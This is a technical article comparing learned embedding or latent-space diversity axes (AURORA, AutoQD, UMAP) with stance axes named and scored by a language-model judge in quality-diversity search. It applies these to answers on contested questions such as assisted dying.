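# Choosing diversity axes for answers to contested questions: embeddings and learned latent spaces compared with stances scored by a language model

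## What a diversity axis is and who decides what it measures

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that look for many good solutions of different kinds, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for one best solution. It comes from evolutionary computation and robotics, where an engineer might want the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. More recently, researchers have applied it to text, such as stories, poems and opinion pieces. It suits contested questions because someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal may want a range of well-argued answers, not just the one a model rates highest. Before the search can start, somebody has to decide what counts as a different answer. A text's descriptor is the number, label or vector that records what kind of text it is, separately from how good it is. Each dimension of the descriptor is an axis.

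### How the search uses an axis

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses the axes and cuts each one into intervals, which divides the space of descriptors into cells. An archive stores at most one solution per cell. Once a first batch of solutions is in the archive, the algorithm repeats a short loop. For texts it runs like this:

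1. Pick a stored text at random.
2. Vary it, usually by having a language model write a new text from the old one.
3. Score the quality of the new text.
4. Compute its descriptor, which determines its cell.
5. Keep the new text if that cell is empty or holds something worse. Otherwise discard it.

Texts compete only with the occupant of their own cell, so the search keeps a mediocre answer of a rare kind even when it discards a strong answer of a common kind. If the descriptor puts two opposed answers in the same cell, the search discards one of them. If it puts two paraphrases in different cells, the search keeps both and counts them as variety.

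Two numbers usually summarise the result. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a text. The QD score is the sum of the best quality $Q_i$ found in each of the $t$ cells, with empty cells counted as 0. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) writes this as $\sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$.

Suppose a single axis has five cells: against in every case, against with exceptions, no side taken, in favor with conditions, and in favor for any adult who asks. Quality runs from 0 to 1. The middle cell is empty, and the texts in the other four score 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, in that order. Coverage is 80% and the QD score is 2.9. A new "against with exceptions" text scoring 0.6 replaces the old one, which raises the QD score to 3.0 and leaves coverage unchanged. A survey of both sides, scoring 0.3, fills the empty cell and brings coverage to 100% and the QD score to 3.3. The algorithm then discards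 a new "in favor with conditions" text scoring 0.85 because the text already in that cell scores 0.9, even though the new text scores higher than every other text in the archive.

Mouret and Clune note that some cells may stay empty permanently, either because no solution with that descriptor exists or because the search fails to find one. For example, if a second axis counted the conditions a text sets on legal access, no text could fill the cell for "against in every case, three conditions". They therefore measure coverage as a share of the cells that a search could fill. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, divide by all the cells in the grid, which is easier because it doesn't require knowing which cells are impossible to fill.

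Both numbers are calculated from the placements as given, so they don't measure whether the axis itself is any good. A search over five bands of text length could get exactly the same 100% and 3.3. The axis that guides a search can also differ from the one used to score it. Pugh and colleagues ran simulated robots through mazes and always scored diversity by the directions a robot had faced during its run. In the easiest maze, the better searches guided by direction scored well. In the hardest maze, they scored lower than searches guided by where the robot ended up, even though the scoring still used direction. So two searches need to be compared on the same fixed scoring axis, and a search that scores well on its own axis may score poorly on another.

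### What a text can differ in

A sentence embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text. Texts that the model treats as similar get vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Which texts count as similar depends on how the model was trained. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, point out that developers mostly train and evaluate these models on tasks like retrieval, which reward closeness between texts that discuss the same topic or answer the same query. A person who endorses one of these texts may reject another.

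A judge is a language model prompted to label or score a text. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used judges on essays from New York Times debates. For each debate with two clear sides, one judge wrote the sides out as short statements, and a second judge scored every essay on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. One of the researchers labelled 20 essays by hand and matched the second judge on 70% of them, which is decent for a five-way choice, but the sample is small.

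Six one-sentence answers to the question "Should assisted dying be legal?" make the differences concrete.

| | Answer | Stance | Conditions and grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Assisted dying should be legal, because people have a right to decide how their own lives end. | For | No conditions; autonomy |
| A2 | The law ought to let adults choose when and how they die, since that choice belongs to nobody else. | For | No conditions; autonomy |
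| A3 | Assisted dying should be illegal, because people have no right to decide how their own lives end. | Against | No exceptions; denies the right to choose |
| A4 | The law should forbid assisted dying, because old, ill and disabled people would feel pressure to stop being a burden. | Against | No exceptions; pressure on vulnerable people |
| A5 | Doctors should be free to help a patient die, but only one who is already terminally ill. | For | Terminal illness only |
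| A6 | Supporters of assisted dying stress personal choice, opponents stress the danger to vulnerable people, and both have serious arguments. | Neither | None of its own |

All six share a topic, which is what a text is about. Style is how a text is written. A1 and A3 are nearly identical in style, while A2 makes the same point as A1 in different words. Sentiment is the emotional tone, positive or negative.

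Stance is the side a text takes on a stated claim. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines it as how someone would answer a proposition, which leaves out emotion. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, discuss a text which warns that a gun ban would only get innocent people killed. Its sentiment is negative and fearful, but its stance favours gun owners. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that in one labelled set of tweets about atheism, 60% were positive in sentiment and 63% opposed atheism, so at least 23% were positive in sentiment while opposing atheism. Similarly, a campaigner for legalisation who describes a slow and painful death will write something as negative as A4 but take the opposite side.

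A stance score depends on the stated claim as much as on the text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) notes that one text can take different stances towards different targets. For example, A5 supports the claim "assisted dying should be legal" and opposes the claim "assisted dying should be legal for any adult who asks". Anyone who builds a stance axis has to write down the claim first, and if the claim is vague, the placements will be open to dispute however good the judge is.

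A position is a stance together with its conditions and its main grounds. A3 and A4 have the same stance but different positions, as do A1 and A5. This distinction probably matters most in a search over contested questions, because a set of answers can balance the sides and still leave out most of the arguments. Kim and colleagues compared essays by 1,039 human writers in 195 debates with essays by five language models. By default, the models supported the proposition in 56.1% of their essays on two-sided questions, compared with 49.7% for the humans. When the prompt asked for essays that varied as widely as possible, the models' share fell to 49.6%. Yet a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. Arguments made by only one writer were the hardest to recover, even when all five models were pooled. An archive with cells for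 "for", "against" and "neither" would look full in a case like this, despite the missing arguments.

Stances are easier to divide into cells than the grounds for them. Daffara and colleagues each rated fifteen concepts from 1 to 5 on how many separate classes researchers use for them. All three raters gave stance a 1 and arguments a 5. A stance axis needs three or five labels. Grounds have no natural list, so an axis for them must either leave some out or group different ones together.

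### Where the axis comes from and what places a text on it

In robotics, choosing an axis settles nearly everything, because an engineer who picks height can measure it with a ruler. Opinions have no ruler, so someone must choose both where the axis comes from and how to place texts on it. The axis can be a direction in which the collected texts happen to vary, or one that somebody names in advance. Either an embedding or a language model judge can then place each text on it. All four combinations exist, although discussions of "embeddings versus judges" tend to assume that embeddings go with learned axes and judges with named ones.

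In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive axes from the data and use an embedding to place texts on them. An embedding model turns each text into 768 numbers, and a method called UMAP reduces these to two while trying to keep neighbouring texts together. Nobody decides what the two dimensions mean, which is perhaps why the researchers add some named measurements, such as sentiment and formality for creative writing. AURORA, an algorithm from robotics, also learns its axes from data.

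A named axis can use embeddings too. In *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) the axis is left against right, and the method starts from clusters of left-leaning and right-leaning posts. It picks the four left–right pairs whose average embeddings are most alike, on the reasoning that such a pair shares its subject matter and differs mainly in side. With $\hat{\mathbf{l}}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ for the two averages in pair $i$, each scaled to length 1, the axis is the mean difference

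$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i - \hat{\mathbf{l}}_i\right),$$

and the score of a post with scaled embedding $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is $\hat{\mathbf{e}} \cdot \mathbf{d}$, positive for right and negative for left. The data supply the numbers here, but somebody decided beforehand which line to draw. A version for assisted dying would pair answers for and against that argue from the same ground, as A1 and A3 do, and average the differences.

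*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) is the obvious example of a named axis scored by a judge. In its text search, a language model rates, for instance, how positive an opinion piece about eating vegetables is.

The least familiar combination takes the axis from the data and uses a judge to place the texts on it. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), judges compare student essays in pairs. A statistical model then uses their verdicts to identify named features, such as control of the thesis, and scores every essay on each one. Two collections of essays produced different features under nearly the same prompts, which suggests that the features come from the essays rather than from the judges' habits. *VibeCheck* (2024) includes a related step that uses a prompt to reduce a long list of candidate axes to a few,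 each with a description of its high and low ends.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, object that axes learned without supervision capture the overall variance in the current solutions, which may not be the variety that anyone wanted. If the collected answers on assisted dying differ mostly in length and tone, the axes will measure length and tone. Named axes, however, miss any variety that nobody thought to name. Ding and colleagues propose showing people three solutions at a time, asking which of two is more like the first, and fitting the axes to their choices. People then decide what the axes measure, but their choices depend on how they understand the instructions. A person comparing A1 with A2 and A3 might pick A3 if they think the question is about wording.

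### Three tests

An axis for contested questions has to pass three tests, whichever combination produced it.

Someone who looks at the texts at either end of an axis should be able to tell what changes between them. A name helps but doesn't guarantee this, since a named axis can combine several concepts, and the *VibeCheck* prompt includes a warning against such axes. For learned axes, researchers can generate labels and ask people to check them. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) did this with axes drawn from the internal activations of language models. For the best model, in 75.6% of human ratings, the texts at the ends of an axis matched its label. Those axes described style, so a learned axis can be quite readable and still have nothing to do with opinions.

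A diversity axis should give the same text the same position each time. A language model judge may score a text differently on a second run, and another judge may give it a different score. An embedding model normally returns the same vector for the same text, but axes fitted to those vectors can change when refitted. Guo and colleagues avoid this by fitting UMAP once, on 1,000 reference texts per task, and then freezing it. Without such stability, a cell may be filled only because a text happened to land there on one run.

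Distance on the axis should follow difference in position. One test of this uses a text $a$, a text $m$ that states the same position in other words, and a text $n$ that reverses the position in nearly the same words. The axis should give $d(a,m) < d(a,n)$, where $d$ is the distance between two placements. Blair and colleagues build their hard cases on this pattern, and A1, A2 and A3 are an example. A plain stance axis places these three correctly. It also puts A3 and A4 in the same place, which is correct for stance but wrong for position, so the test has a weaker form for stance and a stronger form for position.

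The third test is the one an axis can fail while looking sound. Word count, for example, is easy to read and never changes between runs. But A1 and A3 are both 17 words long and A2 is 19, so A1 gets the same score as A3, the answer it contradicts, and a different score from A2, the answer it agrees with.

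## Building axes from embeddings or a learned latent space

A person who picks an axis by hand can pick the wrong one, such as word count. AURORA avoids this choice by learning its axes from the data. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced it so that robots could discover what they can do without an engineer listing the possibilities first.

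### How AURORA learns its axes

One of Cully's test problems is simple enough to follow all the way through. A simulated launcher throws a projectile, and a solution is just two numbers, the direction and the force of the throw. AURORA then runs as follows:

1. Generate some random throws and record raw data on each. Here the data are the projectile's horizontal and vertical positions at 50 moments, so each throw has a record of 100 numbers.
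2. Train an encoder on these records. An encoder is a function that compresses a long record into a few numbers, in this case two.
3. Run every record through the encoder and use the two resulting coordinates as the throw's descriptor.
4. Search as usual, encoding the record of each new throw to get its descriptor.
5. After a while, retrain the encoder on the records of everything now in the archive.
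6. Recompute every stored descriptor with the new encoder, put all the throws back into the archive under the usual rules, and return to step 4.

Cully tried two kinds of encoder. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the records vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If $\mu$ is the average record and the columns of $W$ are the first $k$ directions, the descriptor of a record $x$ is

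$$z = W^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses $x$ to $k$ numbers and one that rebuilds $x$ from them. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt $x$. The search uses only the $k$ numbers. An autoencoder can follow curved patterns that principal components miss, but its training doesn't reward a well-organised latent space. Cully thinks this is why principal components usually gave slightly better diversity.

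Step 6 can remove solutions. Two throws that were far apart under the old encoder may be very close together under the new one, and then the archive keeps only the better throw. Cully reports that the archive often shrank after retraining and then quickly grew back. An archive of answers could lose a text this way even when no new text has been added.

Retraining matters most early on, when the search keeps finding new kinds of solution. Cully therefore retrained after 50, 150, 350, 750, 1,550 and 3,150 of the 5,000 batches, doubling the gap each time. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, instead lengthened the gap by a constant amount, updating at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on. When they made the updates much rarer, coverage fell, most visibly for a six-legged robot. They attribute this to the archive changing so much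 between updates that retraining moved a large share of the descriptors at once.

Why should spreading solutions over a learned space make them more varied in general? Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, give an argument from entropy, a measure of how varied a random quantity is. Let $s$ be the full record and $b$ the descriptor computed from it. Since $s$ completely determines $b$,

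$$H(s) = H(b) + H(s \mid b).$$

The last term is the variety in the records that the descriptor misses. Training the encoder to rebuild records is meant to shrink that term, and the search then raises $H(b)$. Because $H(s) \geq H(b)$, the records must be at least as varied as the descriptors. But $H(s)$ includes every kind of variety in the records, so if the records are texts, new wording counts as much as a new opinion.

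### Controlling the archive's size

A grid needs fixed bounds, which a learned space doesn't have. The coordinates might run from −3 to 3 after one retraining and from −40 to 40 after the next. AURORA therefore uses an archive without cells. It adds a new solution if the distance to the nearest stored solution exceeds a threshold $d_{\min}$. It adds a closer one only if it outperforms that neighbour.

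The right threshold depends on the scale of the space, so it has to change too. Cully's original method sets it by volume. With $D$ for the largest distance between two stored descriptors, $N$ for the number of solutions wanted, $n$ for the number of dimensions and $K$ for a tuning constant,

$$d_{\min} = \frac{D}{(K N)^{1/n}}.$$

This assumes that the descriptors fill a sphere evenly, which is a harmless approximation in two dimensions but a bad one in ten. With $K = 1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the threshold rises from 1% of $D$ in two dimensions to 40% in ten, and very few solutions will be that far from everything already stored. Grillotti and Cully found that archive sizes became unstable above four dimensions, and on one task the archive stayed nearly empty.

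They replaced the volume rule with a feedback rule that looks only at the current number of stored solutions, $|C|$:

$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\bigl(1 + K(|C| - N)\bigr).$$

If the target is 500 texts, the archive holds 600 and $K$ is 0.001, the threshold rises by 10%, which makes it harder for new texts to get in. The algorithm also periodically empties the archive and re-adds only the texts that meet the current threshold, so raising the threshold can remove texts already stored. If this happens too rarely, the threshold climbs too far between clear-outs and the next one deletes too many texts. Coverage was lower with 500 iterations between clear-outs than with 10. With frequent clear-outs, the archive stayed close to its target size at every number of dimensions tested.

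An archive like this has no cells, so reporting coverage requires placing its contents on a separate grid. Grillotti and Cully used a 40 × 40 grid with hand-coded axes, which also let them compare searches that had learned different spaces.

### What the robot experiments found

The projectile problem has known correct axes, because the height and distance of the highest point fully describe a throw's curve. Cully ran one search on those two hand-coded axes and compared its archive with the archives from learned axes, using a divergence score that is 0 when two archives spread their throws in the same way. Principal components scored about 0.05, the autoencoder scored 0.097, and using launch direction and force as the axes scored 0.686. Both sets of learned axes therefore came close to the ones an expert would have picked, and much closer than the launch settings did.

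In a harder task, a robot arm pushed a puck that could bounce off four walls. The hand-coded axes were the puck's final position, and the score measured how many different routes led to each position. The autoencoder version did about as well as the hand-coded one, and the version using principal components did slightly better than both.

Grillotti and Cully then tested AURORA on pictures, which are much less convenient data. For a robot in a maze and for the six-legged robot, the record was a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which an autoencoder compressed. AURORA still covered the final positions almost as well as a search that used final position directly. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), another robotics study, also found that using AURORA's axes instead of predefined ones reduced performance very little.

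Grillotti and Cully attribute the close match to the records, since the final position could be worked out from the raw data in every task. In the maze, the robot's position was practically the only thing that differed between two pictures, so the encoder had little else to learn. The puck records held much more than the final position, and there AURORA found more varied routes, but its best solutions for each final position were of lower average quality than those of the hand-coded search. Essays are more like the puck records than the maze pictures, since two essays on assisted dying differ in far more than their stance.

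The number of latent dimensions also affected what the search found. A picture of the six-legged robot shows both its final position and its body's tilt. With more than two latent dimensions, AURORA reached a wider range of tilts than it did with two, and a wider range than the hand-coded search. In some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back. The range of final positions, however, hardly changed with the number of dimensions. Grillotti and Cully attribute this to a small latent space capturing fewer features of the data. Presumably the first two dimensions mostly encoded position, and the latent space captured tilt only when it had more dimensions.

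The same can happen to stance. If answers vary in three unrelated ways, with a variance of 5 for tone, 3 for length and 1 for stance, the first two principal components will keep tone and length, which make up 89% of the total variance, and drop stance entirely. A third component would recover it. So the share of variance that the axes explain is a poor guide to whether they are worth searching on.

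### Two replies to useless variation

AURORA tries to cover everything a robot can do, including things nobody needs. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, changed it so that it makes finer distinctions where they are useful. Every ten iterations, a separate program tries to solve a practical task with the solutions in the archive, such as walking to a target. A buffer stores the solutions that the program used. Each solution $i$ then gets a relevance score $r_i$, which is 1 divided by its average distance to the 15 nearest solutions in the buffer. The archive measures the distance from $i$ to any other solution $x$ as

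$$d(i, x) = r_i\,\lVert b_i - b_x \rVert.$$

Near the useful solutions, distances get longer. More solutions clear the threshold there, and the archive becomes denser in that region.

When the task was to move forward quickly, the solutions in the relevance-guided archive travelled further on average than AURORA's but covered a smaller range of ways of using the legs. Among solutions that travelled at least 1.4 metres, however, the relevance-guided archive was more varied than AURORA's. When the task was to reach targets, the relevance-guided method needed fewer actions than AURORA, but hand-coded axes did better than both.

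For contested questions, a reader could stand in for the task program by marking the answers worth having. This would help if the useless variety were confined to one region of the space, such as answers that wander off the question. It would help less if the space ignored stance. The formula multiplies every distance from a given text by the same number, so if A1 was closer to A3 than to A2, it still is afterwards. Retraining on the denser archive may eventually shift the axes, but only towards whatever the marked answers differ in most. The human comparisons that Ding and colleagues use, described in the previous section, directly change how similarity is measured.

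Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) argue in *AutoQD* that an encoder that reconstructs a robot's states well may not distinguish its behaviours well. Their method estimates how often a robot controller visits each combination of situation and action, and turns those estimates into a vector of 100 numbers. The distance between two vectors approximates how much the visiting patterns differ, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the approximation improves with more samples and longer vectors.

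The vectors then go through a modified principal component analysis. Each solution gets a weight $w_i$ that grows with its quality, so the axes mostly follow differences among good solutions. A final step rescales each axis. If $q_5$ and $q_{95}$ are the values below which 5% and 95% of the solutions fall, a coordinate $z$ becomes

$$z' = \frac{2\,(z - q_5)}{q_{95} - q_5} - 1,$$

which puts most of the archive between −1 and 1. That solves the problem of missing bounds in another way, because an ordinary grid now fits after every retraining.

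Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared the methods on six simulated robots, with three runs each, and scored all of them on hand-designed axes. AutoQD had a higher average QD score than AURORA on all six robots. It also beat a search that used the hand-designed axes as its descriptor. On a two-legged walker, AutoQD scored about 61,000, AURORA 30,000 and the hand-designed search 18,000. The AURORA version in this comparison encoded only the last state of each trajectory. A version that encoded whole trajectories scored higher, but still below AutoQD every time.

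On one robot, AutoQD filled much of the archive with slow ways of sliding along the ground, and on another with variations in how the feet moved. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect this failure arose because the search found these stable, simple behaviours early, the four learned axes then described differences among them, and the search went on to explore those differences. They worried that weighting by quality would make the problem worse, but the results were practically the same on the one robot where they switched the weighting off.

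A text search seems at least as vulnerable to this. Suppose the first hundred answers about assisted dying all support it for terminally ill patients with safeguards, because that is what the model tends to write. The axes would separate answers that emphasize waiting periods from those that emphasize second medical opinions, and leave little room for answers that oppose the practice altogether. Starting from a deliberately mixed set of answers is an easy precaution.

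AutoQD's first stage has no direct equivalent for essays, since an essay doesn't visit situations or take actions. The weighting and rescaling would work on any vectors, including sentence embeddings.

### From robots to texts

To adapt the procedure to texts, one can replace the robot's record with a sentence embedding and then reduce the embedding to a few axes. Guo and colleagues' pipeline for code and creative writing specifies an option for most of the choices below, but those options may not suit contested questions.

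The first choice is what to embed. Embedding a whole answer is easy, but the result also reflects the answer's style, length and anecdotes, and many embedding models cut off long inputs. Alternatively, a language model can first extract the opinion, for example by stating in one sentence what law the answer supports, on what conditions and why. The opinions extracted from A1 and A2 should be almost the same. Extraction probably improves a position axis more than any later step, but the axes then no longer come purely from the data, because the extraction prompt defines what an opinion is. AURORA had the same issue. Grillotti and Cully point out that the earlier experiments relied on a picture taken from a well-chosen camera angle at the end of the run, which already gave the algorithm a good deal of information about what mattered.

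Extraction also raises a problem when an answer contains several opinions, because the archive needs one descriptor per answer. Averaging the vectors of a point in favour and a point against may give a vector similar to that of a neutral text. Extracting a single summary sentence is safer, as long as the prompt allows for answers like A6 that take no side.

Guo and colleagues use all-mpnet-base-v2, an embedding model from the Sentence-BERT family. For opinions, it makes sense to try a few models on groups of texts like A1, A2 and A3 before the search begins, and to drop any model that puts A1 closer to A3 than to A2. Dimensionality reduction can't be relied on to restore a difference that is barely present in the embedding. The same model also has to be used throughout a search, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

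Principal components are the natural starting point for the reduction. They have almost nothing to tune, they place new texts by the same formula as old ones, and each component captures something the others don't. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis chose them for similar reasons, and because nonlinear methods can distort distances. However, principal components rank directions by variance alone, which is the weakness shown in the tone, length and stance example.

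UMAP, which Guo and colleagues use with 15 neighbours per text, can separate groups that would overlap in a linear projection. But it makes the distances between far-apart groups hard to interpret, so an empty region of the map doesn't necessarily mean that an opinion is missing.

An autoencoder is the most flexible option but needs the most data. Even a small one that goes from 768 numbers to 32, then to 2 and back, has about 49,000 weights, and a text search may have only a thousand texts to train it on. It would be worth copying Cully's precaution of setting aside a quarter of the records and stopping training when the error on them starts to rise.

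Guo and colleagues didn't compare their method with AURORA because, they said, adapting autoencoders to discrete text would take substantial architectural work. That is a fair reason if the autoencoder has to read and reconstruct text. It is less convincing if the autoencoder compresses embeddings, which are ordinary vectors, and AURORA can also use principal components instead of an autoencoder. The AURORA experiments described above all used simulated physical tasks, so they support its use on text only indirectly.

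Adding dimensions captures more of the differences between texts but spreads the search over more cells. With ten intervals per axis, two axes give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and ten give ten billion. Guo and colleagues allowed 500 evaluations per search, which would leave at least 95% of the four-axis grid empty, and hardly any texts would compete for the same cell. With that budget, a search can probably use no more than two to four axes on a coarse grid.

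With Voronoi cells, the number of cells does not depend on the number of dimensions. The user chooses the number of cells, an algorithm spreads that many centre points over a set of reference texts, and each text belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. Cully cites a maze experiment with 20-dimensional descriptors in which a grid search filled 0.5% of its cells and a Voronoi search filled 40%. However, most cells end up where most of the reference texts are. If 900 of 1,000 reference answers favour legalisation, supporters will get most of the cells, and opponents with quite different arguments will have to compete for a few. Guo and colleagues, who use 512 cells for creative writing, add a new centre when a text is far from all the existing ones. But the text's distance from its nearest centre must exceed 90% of the distances between pairs of centres, so a minority view will rarely get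 a new cell this way.

The remaining choice is whether to keep retraining the map, as AURORA does, or freeze it, as Guo and colleagues do. A frozen map keeps runs comparable, but it reflects only the variety in the 1,000 reference texts. Retraining can accommodate a new kind of answer, but it also shifts the positions of the other answers.

A learned space doesn't have to carry the whole descriptor. When Guo and colleagues add their named measurements to the two learned coordinates, the squared distance between two texts becomes

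$$d^2 = \alpha\, d_{\text{learned}}^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, d_{\text{named}}^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.6$. A stance score could go into the named part in just the same way.

### Reading a learned axis afterwards

The simplest way to find out what a finished axis measures is to read the texts at its ends. Someone who hasn't seen the coordinates can sort a shuffled set of perhaps twenty texts from each end and a few from the middle. If that person can't find a difference, any name for the axis would be a guess.

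This works best with principal components, which at least have definite directions. Rotating a UMAP map changes none of the distances in it, so its horizontal axis is no more meaningful than any other direction. Reading the texts region by region works better there. An autoencoder's coordinates are similarly arbitrary.

The second way is to compare the axis with known attributes, such as length, sentiment, author or a stance label. Grillotti and Cully did this by eye, colouring each robot solution by its place in a two-dimensional latent space and then plotting the solutions by their true final positions. For the six-legged robot, the corners of the two plots matched. In the maze, some solutions that were far apart in the latent space had almost the same final position. The map became more orderly when they trained a new encoder from scratch on the same archive, which suggests that repeated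 retraining had caused the disorder. Anyone who plans to interpret an AURORA-style space could make the same check before naming its axes.

With texts, a correlation coefficient serves the same purpose. Even a correlation of 0.6 between an axis and a stance score leaves 64% of the variation along the axis unexplained. Low values are also useful because they rule out explanations. In their creative-writing tests, Guo and colleagues measured how much information the learned coordinates shared with the named ones, on a scale where 0 means none. The result was 0.11, so their UMAP map mostly shows something other than sentiment, formality or reading difficulty.

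The third way is to have a language model propose a label. It gets texts from both ends and describes the difference in a sentence. Models are good at producing plausible descriptions, so the label needs a test on texts that played no part in writing it:

1. Set aside some texts before asking for the label.
2. Draw pairs from them at random, from the whole length of the axis as well as the ends.
3. Give a judge the label and each pair, without the coordinates, and ask which text should score higher.
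4. Count how often the judge's answer agrees with the axis.

Guessing would get about 50 out of 100 pairs right, give or take 5. A score of 55 is therefore very weak evidence for a label, while 80 clearly shows that the label captures some difference between the texts. It also helps to test a few simple labels on the same pairs, such as "the longer text" or "the more emotional text". If one of them also gets 80, the test gives no reason to prefer the more interesting label.

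Even a label that passes may not describe what moves a text along the axis. For example, "opposes or supports legal assisted dying" might get 80 pairs right in a collection where supporters mostly write about a dying relative and opponents about medicine and the law. The axis could then be tracking personal against institutional writing, and the label would pass only because stance and style are correlated. A supporter who makes a dry legal argument would land among the opponents, and the search might discard that answer as a duplicate. More texts from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because they have the same correlation. Someone has to rewrite a text so that it changes sides but otherwise keeps its wording, then check whether it moves along the axis.

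## Building axes that a language model names and scores

A named axis starts with a label, whereas a learned axis is labeled after it is found. Most of the work in building a named axis is therefore wording the question that the language model answers when it scores a response.

### From a question to a coordinate

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, or QDAIF for short, used questions with two possible answers. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the researchers asked the judge whether the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They didn't use the word that the judge would have written. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they took the log-probabilities of the two permitted answers, $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$. The usual way to turn these into one number between 0 and 1 is

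$$z = \frac{e^{\ell_+}}{e^{\ell_+} + e^{\ell_-}}.$$

If the judge gives "positive" a probability of 0.72 and "negative" 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, then $z$ is 0.8.

The researchers divided this range into 20 bins of very unequal width. The two middle bins run from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8, while the outermost bins are 0.005 wide. Fourteen of the 20 lie below 0.05 or above 0.95. The judge scored most texts near 0 or 1, so bins of equal width put most texts at the ends and left a middle bin empty. Small differences near the ends can also reflect meaningful differences in the judge's preference. The step from 0.99 to 0.995 is half as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.8 when measured by $\ell_+ - \ell_-$.

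With the narrow end bins, the opinions ranged from finding vegetables disgusting to preferring them to meat. With equal bins, even the text at the most positive end called vegetables a little boring. But with the same narrow end bins, stories ranging from horror to romance bunched in the middle, and equal bins gave a higher QD score. Bin edges therefore can't simply be carried over from one question to another. It seems safer to score a varied sample first, then read the texts near each proposed edge and check that they differ on either side of it.

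A deeper problem is that $z$ measures how sure the judge is, not how strong the opinion is. "On balance, assisted dying should probably be legal" is mild but plainly in favor, so it may score about as high as a campaigner's speech. A middle score could mean a moderate opinion or a garbled one. One of QDAIF's middle bins held a text whose author repeatedly claims both to like and to dislike vegetables. Its quality score was 0.99 because the quality question covered only whether the text was on topic.

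The poetry experiment used labels chosen by GPT-4 instead of probabilities. For each poem, GPT-4 picked the closest of five genres and the closest of five tones, which gives 25 cells with no bin edges to set. Labels suit differences that have no natural order. However, GPT-4 had to pick one of the five genres even when none fit, so a free-verse poem would be labeled as a haiku, a hymn or another wrong genre. An "other" label would have been an easy fix.

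### Why sentiment is a poor substitute for stance

People who like vegetables tend to write about them in positive words, so sentiment was a reasonable choice for that test. It works much less well for political questions. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) collected stance labels for reader comments on New York Times debates, in a dataset called VAST, and counted the positive and negative words in each comment. Of the comments that supported their topic, 80% had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the opposing comments had more negative than positive words. With 100 comments of each kind, a "positive" cell would contain 80 supporters and up to 59 opponents.

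People often oppose one thing by defending another. A4 opposes assisted dying on behalf of old, ill and disabled people, and a longer version could use many warm words about care and dignity. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that praises Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate. A reader can infer that the tweet's author opposes Donald Trump.

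A language model judge is less crude than word counts. But if it is asked for the sentiment of an opinion on assisted dying, even a good judge might still give the stance for some texts and report the emotional tone for others.

Even a system built to detect stance can rely on sentiment. Allaway and McKeown replaced words in their comments with synonyms of the opposite sentiment and reran two trained stance classifiers. When the swaps made supporting comments mostly negative, one classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell from 0.71 to 0.69, and the other's fell from 0.74 to 0.67. These models were small by current standards, and the swaps made some comments read oddly, but the same test is still an easy way to check a new judge.

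### A stance rubric for assisted dying

A rubric tells the judge what each score means. The obvious first draft for the claim "assisted dying should be legal" is a single scale from against to for:

- 0: illegal for everyone
- 1: illegal for nearly everyone
- 2: in between
- 3: legal for nearly everyone who asks
- 4: legal for everyone who asks

A1 and A2 score 4, and A3 and A4 score 0. A5 would allow help only for terminally ill patients, so it scores 2. A6 takes no side, so it can only score 2 as well. If A6 is slightly better written, the search keeps A6 and discards A5, and the archive loses its only conditional position.

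*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) includes a rubric that deals with part of this problem. Timoneda put political questions to six AI systems and had two language models score the answers. On the abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases, 10 means legal in all cases, and 5 means legal with meaningful limits, presented as a compromise. Before scoring, the judges set aside refusals, which get no score and include answers that list both sides' arguments without endorsing either.

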